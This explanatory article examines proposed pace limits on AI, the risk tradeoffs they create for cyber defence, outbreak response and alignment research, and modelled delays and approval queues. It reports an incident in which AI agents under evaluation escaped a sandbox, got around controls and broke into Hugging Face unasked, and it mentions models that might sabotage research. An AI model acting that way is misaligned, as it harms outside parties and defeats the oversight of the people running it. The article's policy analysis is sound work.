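# Pace limits on AI and the defensive work they would also slow

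## What a pace limit is, and how it can create risks of its own

A pace limit is any rule that caps how fast artificial intelligence (AI) systems may act or how fast their capabilities may advance. Its purpose is to give people time to notice errors, review what a system has done or is about to do, and fix problems. An AI system can take hundreds of steps while a person reads one page of its records. Calls to pause or slow AI go back at least to 2023, and in the summer and autumn of 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies began to make them too.

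Security teams use the same systems to trace intruders, and researchers use them to study how to keep AI under control. A limit that slows AI in general also slows this protective work, so a rule meant to lower one risk can raise others.

### The incident of July 2026

Much of the 2026 debate is about one event. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well two of its models could break into computer systems. The models ran as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. They ran in a sandbox, a test environment sealed off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, some agents escaped the sandbox. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material relevant to their test, and they broke into its production systems to look for it, although nobody had asked them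 to attack the company.

An independent review by METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, estimated that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents traded more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. The techniques were mostly familiar, but an analyst at SANS Internet Storm Center wrote in *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new.

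Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, of which Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. A reviewer who spent one minute on each event would need about 280 hours, or seven working weeks.

OpenAI's staff responded over a period of days. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. They shut it down, made repairs, and let the evaluations resume on 7 July. Agents began reaching the open internet the next day and were inside Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the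 break-in on 20 July. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had by then contained the intrusion by itself and told the police.

This chronology supports a pace limit, but not cleanly, because more time helps only if reviewers understand what they are seeing. Nobody could have reviewed 17,000 actions in a weekend. But the June alert did reach a person, who had time to think and let the run continue. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

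### The case for slowing down

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". ("Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models.) *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reprints it in full. The signers warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools" for pacing that growth, but they do not yet ask anyone to use those tools to slow it.

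The signers want government help because of competition. Experts told Nolan that a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the laboratories want a neutral party that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. The chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta all signed, and Willison (2026) reports 1,324 names by early August. That is still a small minority of staff. Mowshowitz quotes a tally from the day of publication that came to about 4% of the workforce at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter too mild. He doubted that the security measures and oversight it seeks time to develop would be any use against machines that improve themselves.

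Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should slow the growth of capabilities now, for two reasons. The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he said had drastically sped up progress since about that summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident. It did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm that was more capable and no better behaved could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He presents this as a worry, not a calculated estimate.

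The essay also answers an old objection to slowing down, that researchers would have no good use for the extra time. Amodei thinks the objection was right in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them revealed little about the dangers. Researchers can learn more from the ways current models misbehave. If a slowdown gave them even a year or two, and they used it for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend, he believes the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly. On this argument, a delay is valuable mainly for the safety work people finish during it, so a limit that slowed this work as much as everything else would undercut its own purpose.

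Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting". His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company with an employee's level of access, and Anthropic committed to this step immediately. The next steps are coordination among companies in democratic countries and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments.

The proposal split the industry. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it within hours, while the investor Chamath Palihapitiya called it a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). In the same article, Altman grants that safety measures have "significant costs" but considers pacing well worth them. He is referring to slower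 progress, but slower AI may also allow some harms that faster AI would have stopped. Those harms should be counted alongside the risks that a limit is meant to reduce.

### Limits on action and limits on development

Pacing AI can mean limiting either what AI systems do once they are running or how fast more capable systems are developed. A limit on action might be a quota on how many actions an agent may take in an hour, or a requirement for approval. The strictest version is a human-pace cap, under which consequential AI actions wait until a person has reviewed them. To limit development, a government might cap compute, the computing power a developer may use to train and run its models. It might instead impose a waiting period after a new model is built, during which the developer may not use it to improve later models. According to the summary in *A 60-day waiting period would delay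 ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

The argument for limiting an AI agent's actions is that a person who sees each command before it runs may catch a bad one. But each review adds minutes or hours to the agent's work. This delay is most harmful against an adversary who does not wait, such as a criminal whose software doesn't follow the quota that a hospital's software must.

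The argument for slowing AI development is that understanding of the models lags behind their abilities, and a delay lets it catch up. Existing models keep running at full speed, so a security team loses nothing on the day the rule takes effect, but it goes without the better tool it would have had some months later. Attackers also go without that tool if the rule binds their suppliers, which makes the net effect harder to work out than for a cap on how fast models act.

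The July incident shows how differently a quota and a waiting period can work. A tight quota on outbound connections would have hampered the agents directly, unless they had found a way around it, as they did with other controls. A waiting period would probably have changed nothing that weekend, because the agents were taking part in a safety test, and testing is a large part of what a waiting period is for.

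Some rules apply the kind of approval requirement used to cap an AI's actions to the work of AI development. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) discusses the principle that an AI system may upgrade itself, or any other AI, only if people have expressly agreed to the work and take part in it. The paper adds that the criteria for "meaningful" approval remain unclear. This is a serious gap, because someone could comply with the rule by clicking "approve" 17,000 times without reviewing anything.

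### Target risks and countervailing risks

Regulators met this problem long before AI. The terms for it come from *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), Graham and Wiener's study of health and environmental rules. The target risk is the one a rule is supposed to lower, and a countervailing risk is one the rule itself raises. Airbags are a clear example. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, Wiener (1998) cites 1997 US government figures showing that passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, while driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 people.

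Graham and Wiener sort outcomes by whether the countervailing risk is the same type as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's 1996 review of their book, gives the four definitions. The examples in the last column apply them to pace limits.

| Outcome | Type of risk | People affected | Example from a pace limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same | A company makes all its AI agents wait for approval so that none can break into its systems; its defensive agents wait too, and outside agents that do get in stay longer. |
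| Risk substitution | Different | Same | A country slows AI to guard its people against runaway agents, and the same people face a slower response to an epidemic. |
| Risk transfer | Same | Different | A cap at home leads developers to move risky experiments to a country without one, whose residents now bear the danger. |
| Risk transformation | Different | Different | A rule that protects one country's networks from runaway agents delays a model that a health ministry abroad needs to detect an outbreak. |

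A case's row in the table depends on how broadly the analyst describes the target risk. If the target is "cyber intrusion", slower cyber defence is an offset, and the analyst can measure both effects in the same unit and net them. The same delay is a substitution if the target is "loss of control over AI", because the analyst then has to weigh unlike harms against each other. In *The low‐carbon risk society*, Sovacool (2024) gathered 75 published examples of risk tradeoffs and found between 14 and 25 of each of the four types. He picked the examples for variety, so the counts are weak evidence of how common each type is.

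The framework is easy to misuse, and Wiener is careful about this. He writes that his point is "absolutely not that regulation always hurts". He thinks US risk regulation had almost surely helped more than it hurt over the previous three decades, and that some of the tradeoffs people allege are exaggerated. He also insists on counting only the risk a rule adds. Workers who clean up toxic sites face dangers there, but they would have faced some danger in another job, so only the difference counts as a risk of the cleanup rule. The same correction applies to a pace limit. If a hospital takes two weeks to install a security update for unrelated reasons, a one-hour approval step on the AI that wrote the update adds only an hour to the delay.

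Even so, Graham and Wiener found that regulators often overlook countervailing risks, and their reasons fit AI well. Recent and visible disasters dominate attention, agencies answer only for the risks in their mandates, and the people who bear the side effects may have no voice in the decision. A swarm of rogue agents would make headlines, but an infection that could have been prevented by a model released sooner looks like any other infection. Esty found their remedy, treating "the whole patient", too abstract to be of much use. He also describes a suspicion among environmentalists that risk analysis is a covert form of deregulation. An AI company that dislikes a limit has an obvious motive to find countervailing risks in it. Esty replied to the environmentalists that bad risk analysis calls for better analysis, and that the tradeoffs exist whether or not anyone examines them.

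A related mistake is to treat standing still as the safe option. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a post that takes the idea from the writer Lewis Anslow, illustrates it with nuclear power. Opponents of nuclear plants did not campaign for coal, but demand for electricity kept growing, and where they delayed reactors the result was more coal. Halting AI progress would likewise leave today's systems in use, along with the disinformation and job losses they already cause. The post calls the choice "a risk-risk tradeoff" and says the balance is open to debate. The nuclear example also depends on demand that kept growing while the technology stood still, so applying it to AI requires identifying something that would keep growing during a halt. For defensive work, the candidates are attackers who already have capable models, and diseases, which spread regardless of the rules on AI.

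### Uniform limits and defensive exemptions

Defensive uses of AI prevent, detect or repair harm. Three matter most here because delaying them creates risk. The first is cyber defence, which includes responding to intrusions and fixing software flaws before anyone exploits them. The second is responding to disease outbreaks, whether natural or deliberate. The third is AI-assisted alignment research, which the case for buying time partly depends on.

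A uniform limit applies equally to every use, including these three. A defensive exemption frees stated defensive uses from all or part of the limit. In Graham and Wiener's terms, switching off an airbag trades adult lives for children's, while a "smart" airbag that saves more of both is better than either choice. An exemption is similarly meant to keep the limit's protection against runaway or misused AI without giving up the protection that AI provides.

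Hugging Face's response to the July attack shows why such a clause is needed and why it is hard to write. When its staff tried to use commercial AI models to help analyse the intrusion, the providers' safety filters could not tell an incident responder from an attacker, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The company instead rebuilt the timeline using GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own machines. The filters were not a pace limit, but they hindered defensive work just as a badly drafted limit would, because the work is dual use, meaning that the same tool or finding serves both attack and defence. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defence. This is an exemption of a sort, but OpenAI granted it after the intrusion was over, when it could identify the company as a defender.

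## Working out what a given limit would slow

A pace limit needs a defensive exemption only if it slows defensive work, and a proposal's name rarely shows whether it does. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what "pacing" would involve, so opponents attack plans that supporters never proposed and supporters promise benefits that would not follow. Reading each proposal for four details avoids this confusion: whom it binds, which activity it caps, what starts and ends the cap, and which uses it leaves unrestricted.

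### One idea in three wordings

Three proposals from 2026 would make an AI developer wait before using a new model in its own work. They differ in what the developer may do with the model in the meantime.

Amodei's waiting period is the narrowest limit. According to the wording quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), it would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first and cover any frontier model whose capabilities are "significantly greater". A qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. During the wait, the developer could not use the model "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models", but could sell it, defend its own network with it, or use it to study alignment.

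*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a wider rule. Companies could do AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. The rule would cover safety research too, though the group would ideally exempt it, along with testing and monitoring. It would drop these exemptions if they made the rule too complex or too easy to game.

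*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes the widest rule. Before using a checkpoint (a saved version of a model) internally for anything except safety testing, a developer would have to file the checkpoint's digital fingerprint with an auditor and then wait a set number of days, which might start at 10 and rise to 90. During the wait, the company's security staff could not use the new model to search their own network for flaws. Alignment researchers could test the model but could not use it as an assistant. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

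Alignment researchers would therefore lose no time under Amodei's rule, at least ten days under annawang's, and up to nine months under the AI Futures Project's if that rule dropped its carve-outs.

Limits also differ in when they apply. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) separates unconditional limits, which apply throughout, from conditional ones, which apply only when a company crosses a capability threshold or fails a risk assessment. A conditional limit may restrict one company but not its rival, or lapse after a week.

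### Five limits

A human-pace cap applies to anyone who runs AI agents, including hospitals, banks and security firms as well as AI developers. The delay starts when an agent proposes a consequential action and ends when a person approves or rejects it. Its length depends on how many reviewers are available, and overnight there may be none. Which actions the cap slows depends almost entirely on how "consequential" is defined. If disconnecting a server counts as consequential but reading its logs does not, an agent can investigate an intrusion at full speed but must wait for approval to stop it.

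Amodei's wording for the waiting period leaves some details open. The rule could bind only the developer, or also a rival AI company that rents the model. "Significantly greater" needs a measure, since the rule presumably exempts small updates. It also matters when the wait starts. Anthropic's shorter version, described below, runs from the end of training, so a company that spends two months testing a model would use up most of the wait before releasing it to customers.

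*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a later proposal from the AI Futures Project, would cap the share of compute that AI companies use for capabilities research, for example at 15%. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, and outside auditors would verify the figures. In one illustration, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research, 19% in serving customers, 4% in research that does not advance capabilities, and 4% in monitoring for misuse. After one possible reallocation, capabilities research falls to 19%, serving customers rises to 51%, and the two safety uses rise to 11% each. The cap has no built-in end date, but Larsen and Dean see it as a way to buy time for a more durable regime.

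Their deliberately broad definition of capabilities research includes any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. An alignment technique that makes models more useful could therefore count against the cap, as could training on customer conversations.

Security firms and health agencies that rent a model are customers, so they gain when compute moves from research to customers. A regulator could also move compute from customers to research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that must find extra compute for safety research and can take it either from customers or from capabilities research. If it takes the compute from customers, new capabilities arrive on schedule but customers get less service in the meantime, so defenders would have the newest model on time but less capacity to run it.

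The fourth limit is a release lag, which keeps a new model from outside users as well as from the developer's own researchers. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, distinguish it from a lag that applies only inside the company. Under an internal lag, as Lifland points out, a company could have its publicly released model do AI research outside and then bring the results back in. A release lag prevents this because nobody outside has the model either, but it makes every outside defender wait in order to stop a few AI developers from cheating.

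The last proposal is from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's hub for AI evaluation, to work out in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and where the thresholds should lie. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would consider steering its staff and compute away from the risky research and toward either diffusion, meaning the wider use of existing AI, or work that makes AI safer and society more resilient. IFP uses the word "incentivizing", so this is closer to a planned subsidy or bargain than to a ban. IFP does not argue that the automation of AI research justifies a slowdown today, and it adds that progress paced in this way might still be much faster than today's.

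### What the limits do to defenders

The table applies each limit to cyber defence, outbreak response and AI-assisted alignment research. "Direct" means the rule delays work with models that already exist. "Indirect" means defenders keep their current models but get the next one later.

| Limit | Cyber defence | Outbreak response | AI-assisted alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-pace cap on actions | Direct: an agent that finds an intruder must wait before it cuts off a machine or cancels a password. | Direct where agents order tests or send alerts; small where they only draft analysis that a person reads anyway. | Direct if the rule treats launching an experiment as a consequential action, because agents may launch hundreds. |
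| Amodei's waiting period | Indirect: security teams may use the new model at once, but its successor comes later. | Indirect: health agencies may use the new model as soon as the developer releases it. | Mostly indirect: the wait covers an alignment project only if it also enhances future models. |
| 15% cap on capabilities compute | Indirect, with a gain: more compute for customers means more capacity to run existing models. | Indirect, with the same gain; but a developer that trains a more capable biology model may have to count it under the cap. | Mixed: pure safety work can get more compute, while work that also raises capabilities competes for the 15%. |
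| Release lag | Direct: defenders work with an older model, as do attackers who depend on the same supplier. | Direct: health agencies work with an older model while the disease spreads at its usual rate. | Direct: outside researchers wait, and so do the developer's own unless the rule exempts safety work. |
| IFP's conditional plan | None before the threshold; afterwards probably faster, because resources move to resilience and wider use. | None before the threshold; afterwards probably faster for the same reason. | Probably faster after the threshold, unless new oversight rules slow automated experiments. |

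The human-pace cap and the release lag apply directly to all three uses. Amodei's waiting period barely affects them, because as worded it bars only work that enhances future models. It would not cut off security analysts' access to new models, so a security company would be mistaken to oppose it for that reason.

A waiting period could even put defenders ahead if it lets a developer sell a model before using it for its own research, because the public would get the model first. The AI Futures Project calls this a "negative internal-public gap" and considers it good for society's ability to respond. This depends on the developer choosing to release the model, which a waiting period does not require.

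The strictness of a limit is a poor guide to its effect on defenders. The AI Futures Project's most drastic option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which a government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. Cyber defenders would keep all released models and have more capacity to run them. Alignment researchers inside the companies would fare much worse, because the rule would leave them no compute. The group says reserving some compute for safety research would be desirable but would complicate the rule.

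A release lag can also leave defenders behind foreign competitors. The AI Futures Project estimates the US lead over China in raw capabilities at about four to eight months. It proposed its nine-month lag only for AI research. If the same lag applied to release, a US hospital limited to US models might work with older technology than an attacker who had downloaded a Chinese model. The gap could be smaller, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. The group thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped altogether.

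IFP's row is the most favourable in the table, partly because its plan is the least specific. IFP asks that near-term policies minimise any slowdown in the spread of existing AI, which protects defenders who use it. However, the guidelines it wants would specify levels of human oversight for automated research and for models that go on learning while in use. If officials set those levels high, they would reintroduce a human-pace cap on automated alignment research and on any security tool that learns from the attacks it encounters.

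A defensive use outside the federal waiting period might still fall under a stricter state one if states can go further than federal law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei says that states should be free to do so in most areas and that a federal law should be mainly a floor.

### How much delay each limit would cause

Defenders need to know how long the limits on development would delay the next models. The available estimates come from Lifland, Larsen and Dean, who all write for the AI Futures Project and favour a slowdown. Their milestones include full automation of AI research, meaning AI that matches the best human researchers, and, later, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. An "intelligence explosion" is very rapid progress through recursive self-improvement, and "takeoff" is the period in which this happens.

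| Limit | Assumptions | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on capabilities compute | Starts in January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait of 14 days | Applies throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks and about 4 weeks to the same two milestones |
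| Six-week delay to one training run | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

These figures are rough. Lifland says his figures for the waiting periods are medians of wide distributions, and he calls his assumptions for the longer wait generous because Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. The milestones also differ, so the year in the first row and the two months in the second are not strictly comparable. Gould and Bostock's figure of 126 days for a 60-day wait is about twice Lifland's two months, but it refers to superintelligence, a more advanced milestone, and is in line with his estimate for white-collar work.

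These differences come from what each limit takes away. A waiting period forces researchers to work with an older model, which slows them more the faster models improve. If the newest model becomes twice as helpful to researchers every year, a model that is 75 days old is only about 13% less helpful than the newest. If helpfulness doubled every month, it would be about 82% less helpful. So a wait has little effect at first and much more later, when AI does most of the research and improves quickly.

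A compute cap would slow AI progress immediately. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labour includes the work of AI systems, and compute is what researchers use to test ideas. If a company cut research compute from 64% to 15% of its total compute and labour stayed the same, progress would fall to about 52% of its former rate under this equation. The real drop would probably be larger, because the AI systems that contribute labour also need compute to run.

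The six-week delay to a training run has so little effect because the company's researchers keep finding better algorithms and data. The postponed run uses these improvements and makes up most of the lost time. Lifland calls the stock of unused improvements a "software overhang". He warns that it can lead to a sudden burst of progress once training resumes, and that others may steal the improvements in the meantime. A rule that only delays training runs would thus give defenders a long quiet period followed by a large jump in what attackers can do.

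### Anthropic's voluntary steps

Anthropic has begun to apply some of these limits to itself. On 30 November Amodei announced a 14-day wait, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he recommends for everyone. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the wait is an experiment that starts after the company trains a model that "advances the frontier" and covers only research meant to make future models more capable. Lifland considers even this wait "non-negligible" and useful as practice.

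The company also delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It did so mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety work fell short. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's estimate of two or three days is compatible with this, because a six-week delay can lose a company sales and still do little to slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities. The estimate also leaves out what Anthropic did with the time.

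The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count doesn't show how serious the issues were, so some may have been trivial. Still, the pace limit sped up defensive work in this case, because people who would have been busy with a training run were free to do repairs.

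Anthropic has also held back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. The pause matters most to outside defenders because it works like a release lag. The 14-day wait drew more attention but does not slow their work.

### Caps, lags or safety cases

People who agree that AI development should slow down disagree about how to do it. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, would rather block the internal use of new models than move compute around. In response, elifland and romeo of the AI Futures Project judge compute caps to be similar to lags or slightly better. They think the best policy would combine the immediate effect of a cap with the longer-term benefits of a lag.

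This dispute is partly about what drives progress. METR estimated that AI accounted for 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. That would favour a lag, which denies researchers the newest AI. Tadepalli replies that a company with more productive researchers will also buy more compute for their experiments. Once he allows for this, AI's share falls below half, and the case for restricting compute gets stronger.

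The main weakness of a cap is its timing. The AI Futures Project conceded in August that a constant cap provides most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. Extra time is more useful later, when mistakes are more dangerous and models are better at helping with alignment. A lag slows progress more in that later period. It also delays the point at which a new model could sabotage research or shape its successor to its own ends. People who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly can easily accept a lag, since they would expect it to have little effect. The drawback of a lag is that auditors must judge whether a given piece of work counts as AI research.

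Gan's model gives a reason to doubt that cutting capabilities research would reduce risk much. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving compute from customers to early safety research lowers it to 51% in the baseline. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. If the initial risk is 25%, moving compute alone lowers it to 14%, again within a point of the best rule. These figures depend on how quickly safety research yields results, which nobody has measured for alignment. The model also assumes that customers lose only services, although some use those services to prevent harm.

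A third camp would tie the pace to evidence of safety. Amodei's plan includes this as well as the waiting period. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he wants to block the training or deployment of models past certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". A company would have to present a safety case, a reasoned argument that its model will not cause serious harm. Such a rule is attractive because it targets risk instead of speed. It rewards a company for choosing a safer design and allows a model to proceed when the evidence is good.

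In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to show that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on contestable judgement under heavy commercial pressure, and companies might carry on as before with official approval. Westover also thinks the rule would act too late, only once danger was imminent. In August the AI Futures Project had called a well-run regime of this kind its ideal, but said that it needed more preparation and that a hostile government could use it against a company it disliked. A compute cap leaves less room for such abuse because it treats all companies alike.

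A disagreement about how much time alignment needs underlies the choice of method. Amodei believes careful choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, so he sees a two-month delay as a start.

A safety-case rule is the hardest of the three for defenders to plan around. If it blocks deployment, it works like a release lag with no fixed end. A security team can prepare for a model it knows will arrive in 60 days, but nobody can tell the team when an auditor will be convinced.

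## Estimating the cost of delay in responding to cyber intrusions

When a human-pace cap makes a security agent wait an hour for permission, the harm depends on how far the intruder can get in that hour. Security firms publish measurements of how quickly intruders advance every year, so analysts can at least roughly estimate the harm.

### Where approval adds time

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment. The attacker starts by taking over one computer or account, which is rarely worth much by itself. To lock the whole network, the attacker needs an administrator's privileges. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, describes a common way to get them. When a technician logs on to an employee's computer remotely, the computer keeps a scrambled form of the technician's password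 in memory. An attacker who controls that computer can copy the scrambled password and use it to log on elsewhere. The attacker moves from machine to machine until one of them gives control of the network, then copies valuable data and locks everything.

On the defender's side, detection software raises an alert. An analyst checks that it is not a false alarm and declares an incident. Other people then review the incident and agree on a response before someone isolates the machine and cancels the stolen passwords. Hutchins writes that this can take days, and that ransomware often strikes after analysts have declared an incident but before anyone has begun to contain it. Many organisations' own procedures therefore already limit them to human pace, and a legal cap would add little delay. It would add more for organisations that have automated their response or are about to.

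Requiring approval does the most harm at the isolation step, because the intruder keeps access while defenders wait. Reconnecting machines afterwards can usually wait an hour. One intrusion can also require many isolation decisions. If the attacker has reached five machines and stolen five passwords, defenders who need approval for each action need ten approvals, and a single password that still works may let the attacker back in.

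### How fast attackers move

The large incident-response firms published new figures in 2026, based on attacks from late 2024 and 2025. CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time an attacker takes to get from the first foothold to another machine or a more privileged account. CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks* reports CrowdStrike's latest average. Unit 42, part of Palo Alto Networks, drew on more than 750 cases in over 50 countries, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026*. The last two rows of the table come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. The first of these is from Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*.

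| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average breakout time | About 48 minutes (implied by a 65% rise in speed) | 29 minutes |
| Time to data theft in the fastest quarter of intrusions | 285 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Median time from first access to hand-off to a second criminal group | More than 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds |
| Median time an intruder stays undetected | 11 days | 14 days |

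The 22-second hand-off time is the least useful of these figures for estimating the cost of delay, though it is the most alarming. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that hand-offs from one group of attackers to another appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. The time fell largely because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the initial infection, so it does not measure how fast attackers spread through a network. Still, it means that a seemingly minor alert can become a major break-in very quickly, as Mandiant warns.

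The 29-minute average breakout time is a better benchmark. Hutchins points out that the organisation's whole response, from first alert to containment, has to fit within it, so a 30-minute approval would use up all of that time. No approval process could keep up with the fastest breakout CrowdStrike recorded, which took 27 seconds. By contrast, some spies stay hidden for weeks, and an extra hour lengthens a 14-day stay by only 0.3%.

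These firms also sell faster response, which is a reason to treat their conclusions with care. *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try* (Witts, 2026) quotes Francis deSousa, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, who told a security conference in March that only AI can fight AI. He put breakout times at under 30 seconds, which is close to CrowdStrike's single fastest case and about 60 times shorter than its average. The firms' samples are also skewed because clients call them in when something has gone badly wrong, so attacks that automatic defences stopped in the first minute are mostly missing.

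### The rise in AI-enabled attacks in autumn 2026

The 2025 figures predate the wide use of agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let AI agents carry out stages of an attack. Security testers built many of them to probe their clients' defences, and criminals now use them too. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of security updates. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

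US agencies followed within two weeks. In CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reports "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) dates such campaigns to October at the latest. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.)

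The size of the rise is uncertain. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that CISA would not say how many federal agencies the attackers had breached. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that officials attributed most of November's widely reported technology outages to technical faults, so not every recent failure should be counted as an attack.

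Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes the British finding that attackers exploit no new weaknesses and use common tools, but work faster, more persistently and at low cost. CISA likewise finds that attackers use the same techniques at greater speed and scale. Under a human-pace cap, a reviewer therefore has to deal with more attacks as well as faster ones.

### The approval queue

Suppose one reviewer handles 12 requests an hour and requests arrive at random. Queueing theory gives the average delay, including the review itself, as 1/(12 − arrivals per hour) hours. The last column of the table shows how often the delay would exceed the average breakout time.

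| Requests per hour | Average delay | Decisions that take more than 29 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes | 6% |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 38% |
| 11 | 1 hour | 62% |
| 11.5 | 2 hours | 79% |
| 12 or more | Grows without limit | Nearly all, eventually |

When requests rise from 10 to 11.5 an hour, the workload grows by 15% but the delay quadruples. Requests come in clusters, and a reviewer who is busy 96% of the time has almost no spare time to clear them. The formula assumes that some reviews take much longer than others. If every review took exactly five minutes, the delays at 10 and 11.5 requests an hour would be roughly half as long, but delays would still grow without limit at 12 or more.

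A mass attack pushes the queue far past that point. At 60 requests an hour, the backlog grows by 48 an hour, so after two hours 96 requests are waiting and the next one will take eight hours. A human-pace cap therefore causes the longest delays when the organisation most needs a quick response. Martin reports that the new attack frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, which normally favours defenders, but under a cap each detection can add a request to the queue. An attacker who knew about the cap could set off harmless alarms to keep the reviewer busy during the real attack.

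In ordinary times, at 11.5 requests an hour, a second reviewer would cut the average delay from two hours to about six and a half minutes. To keep up with 60 requests an hour, an organisation would need at least six reviewers on duty day and night. Few hospitals or town councils could pay for that.

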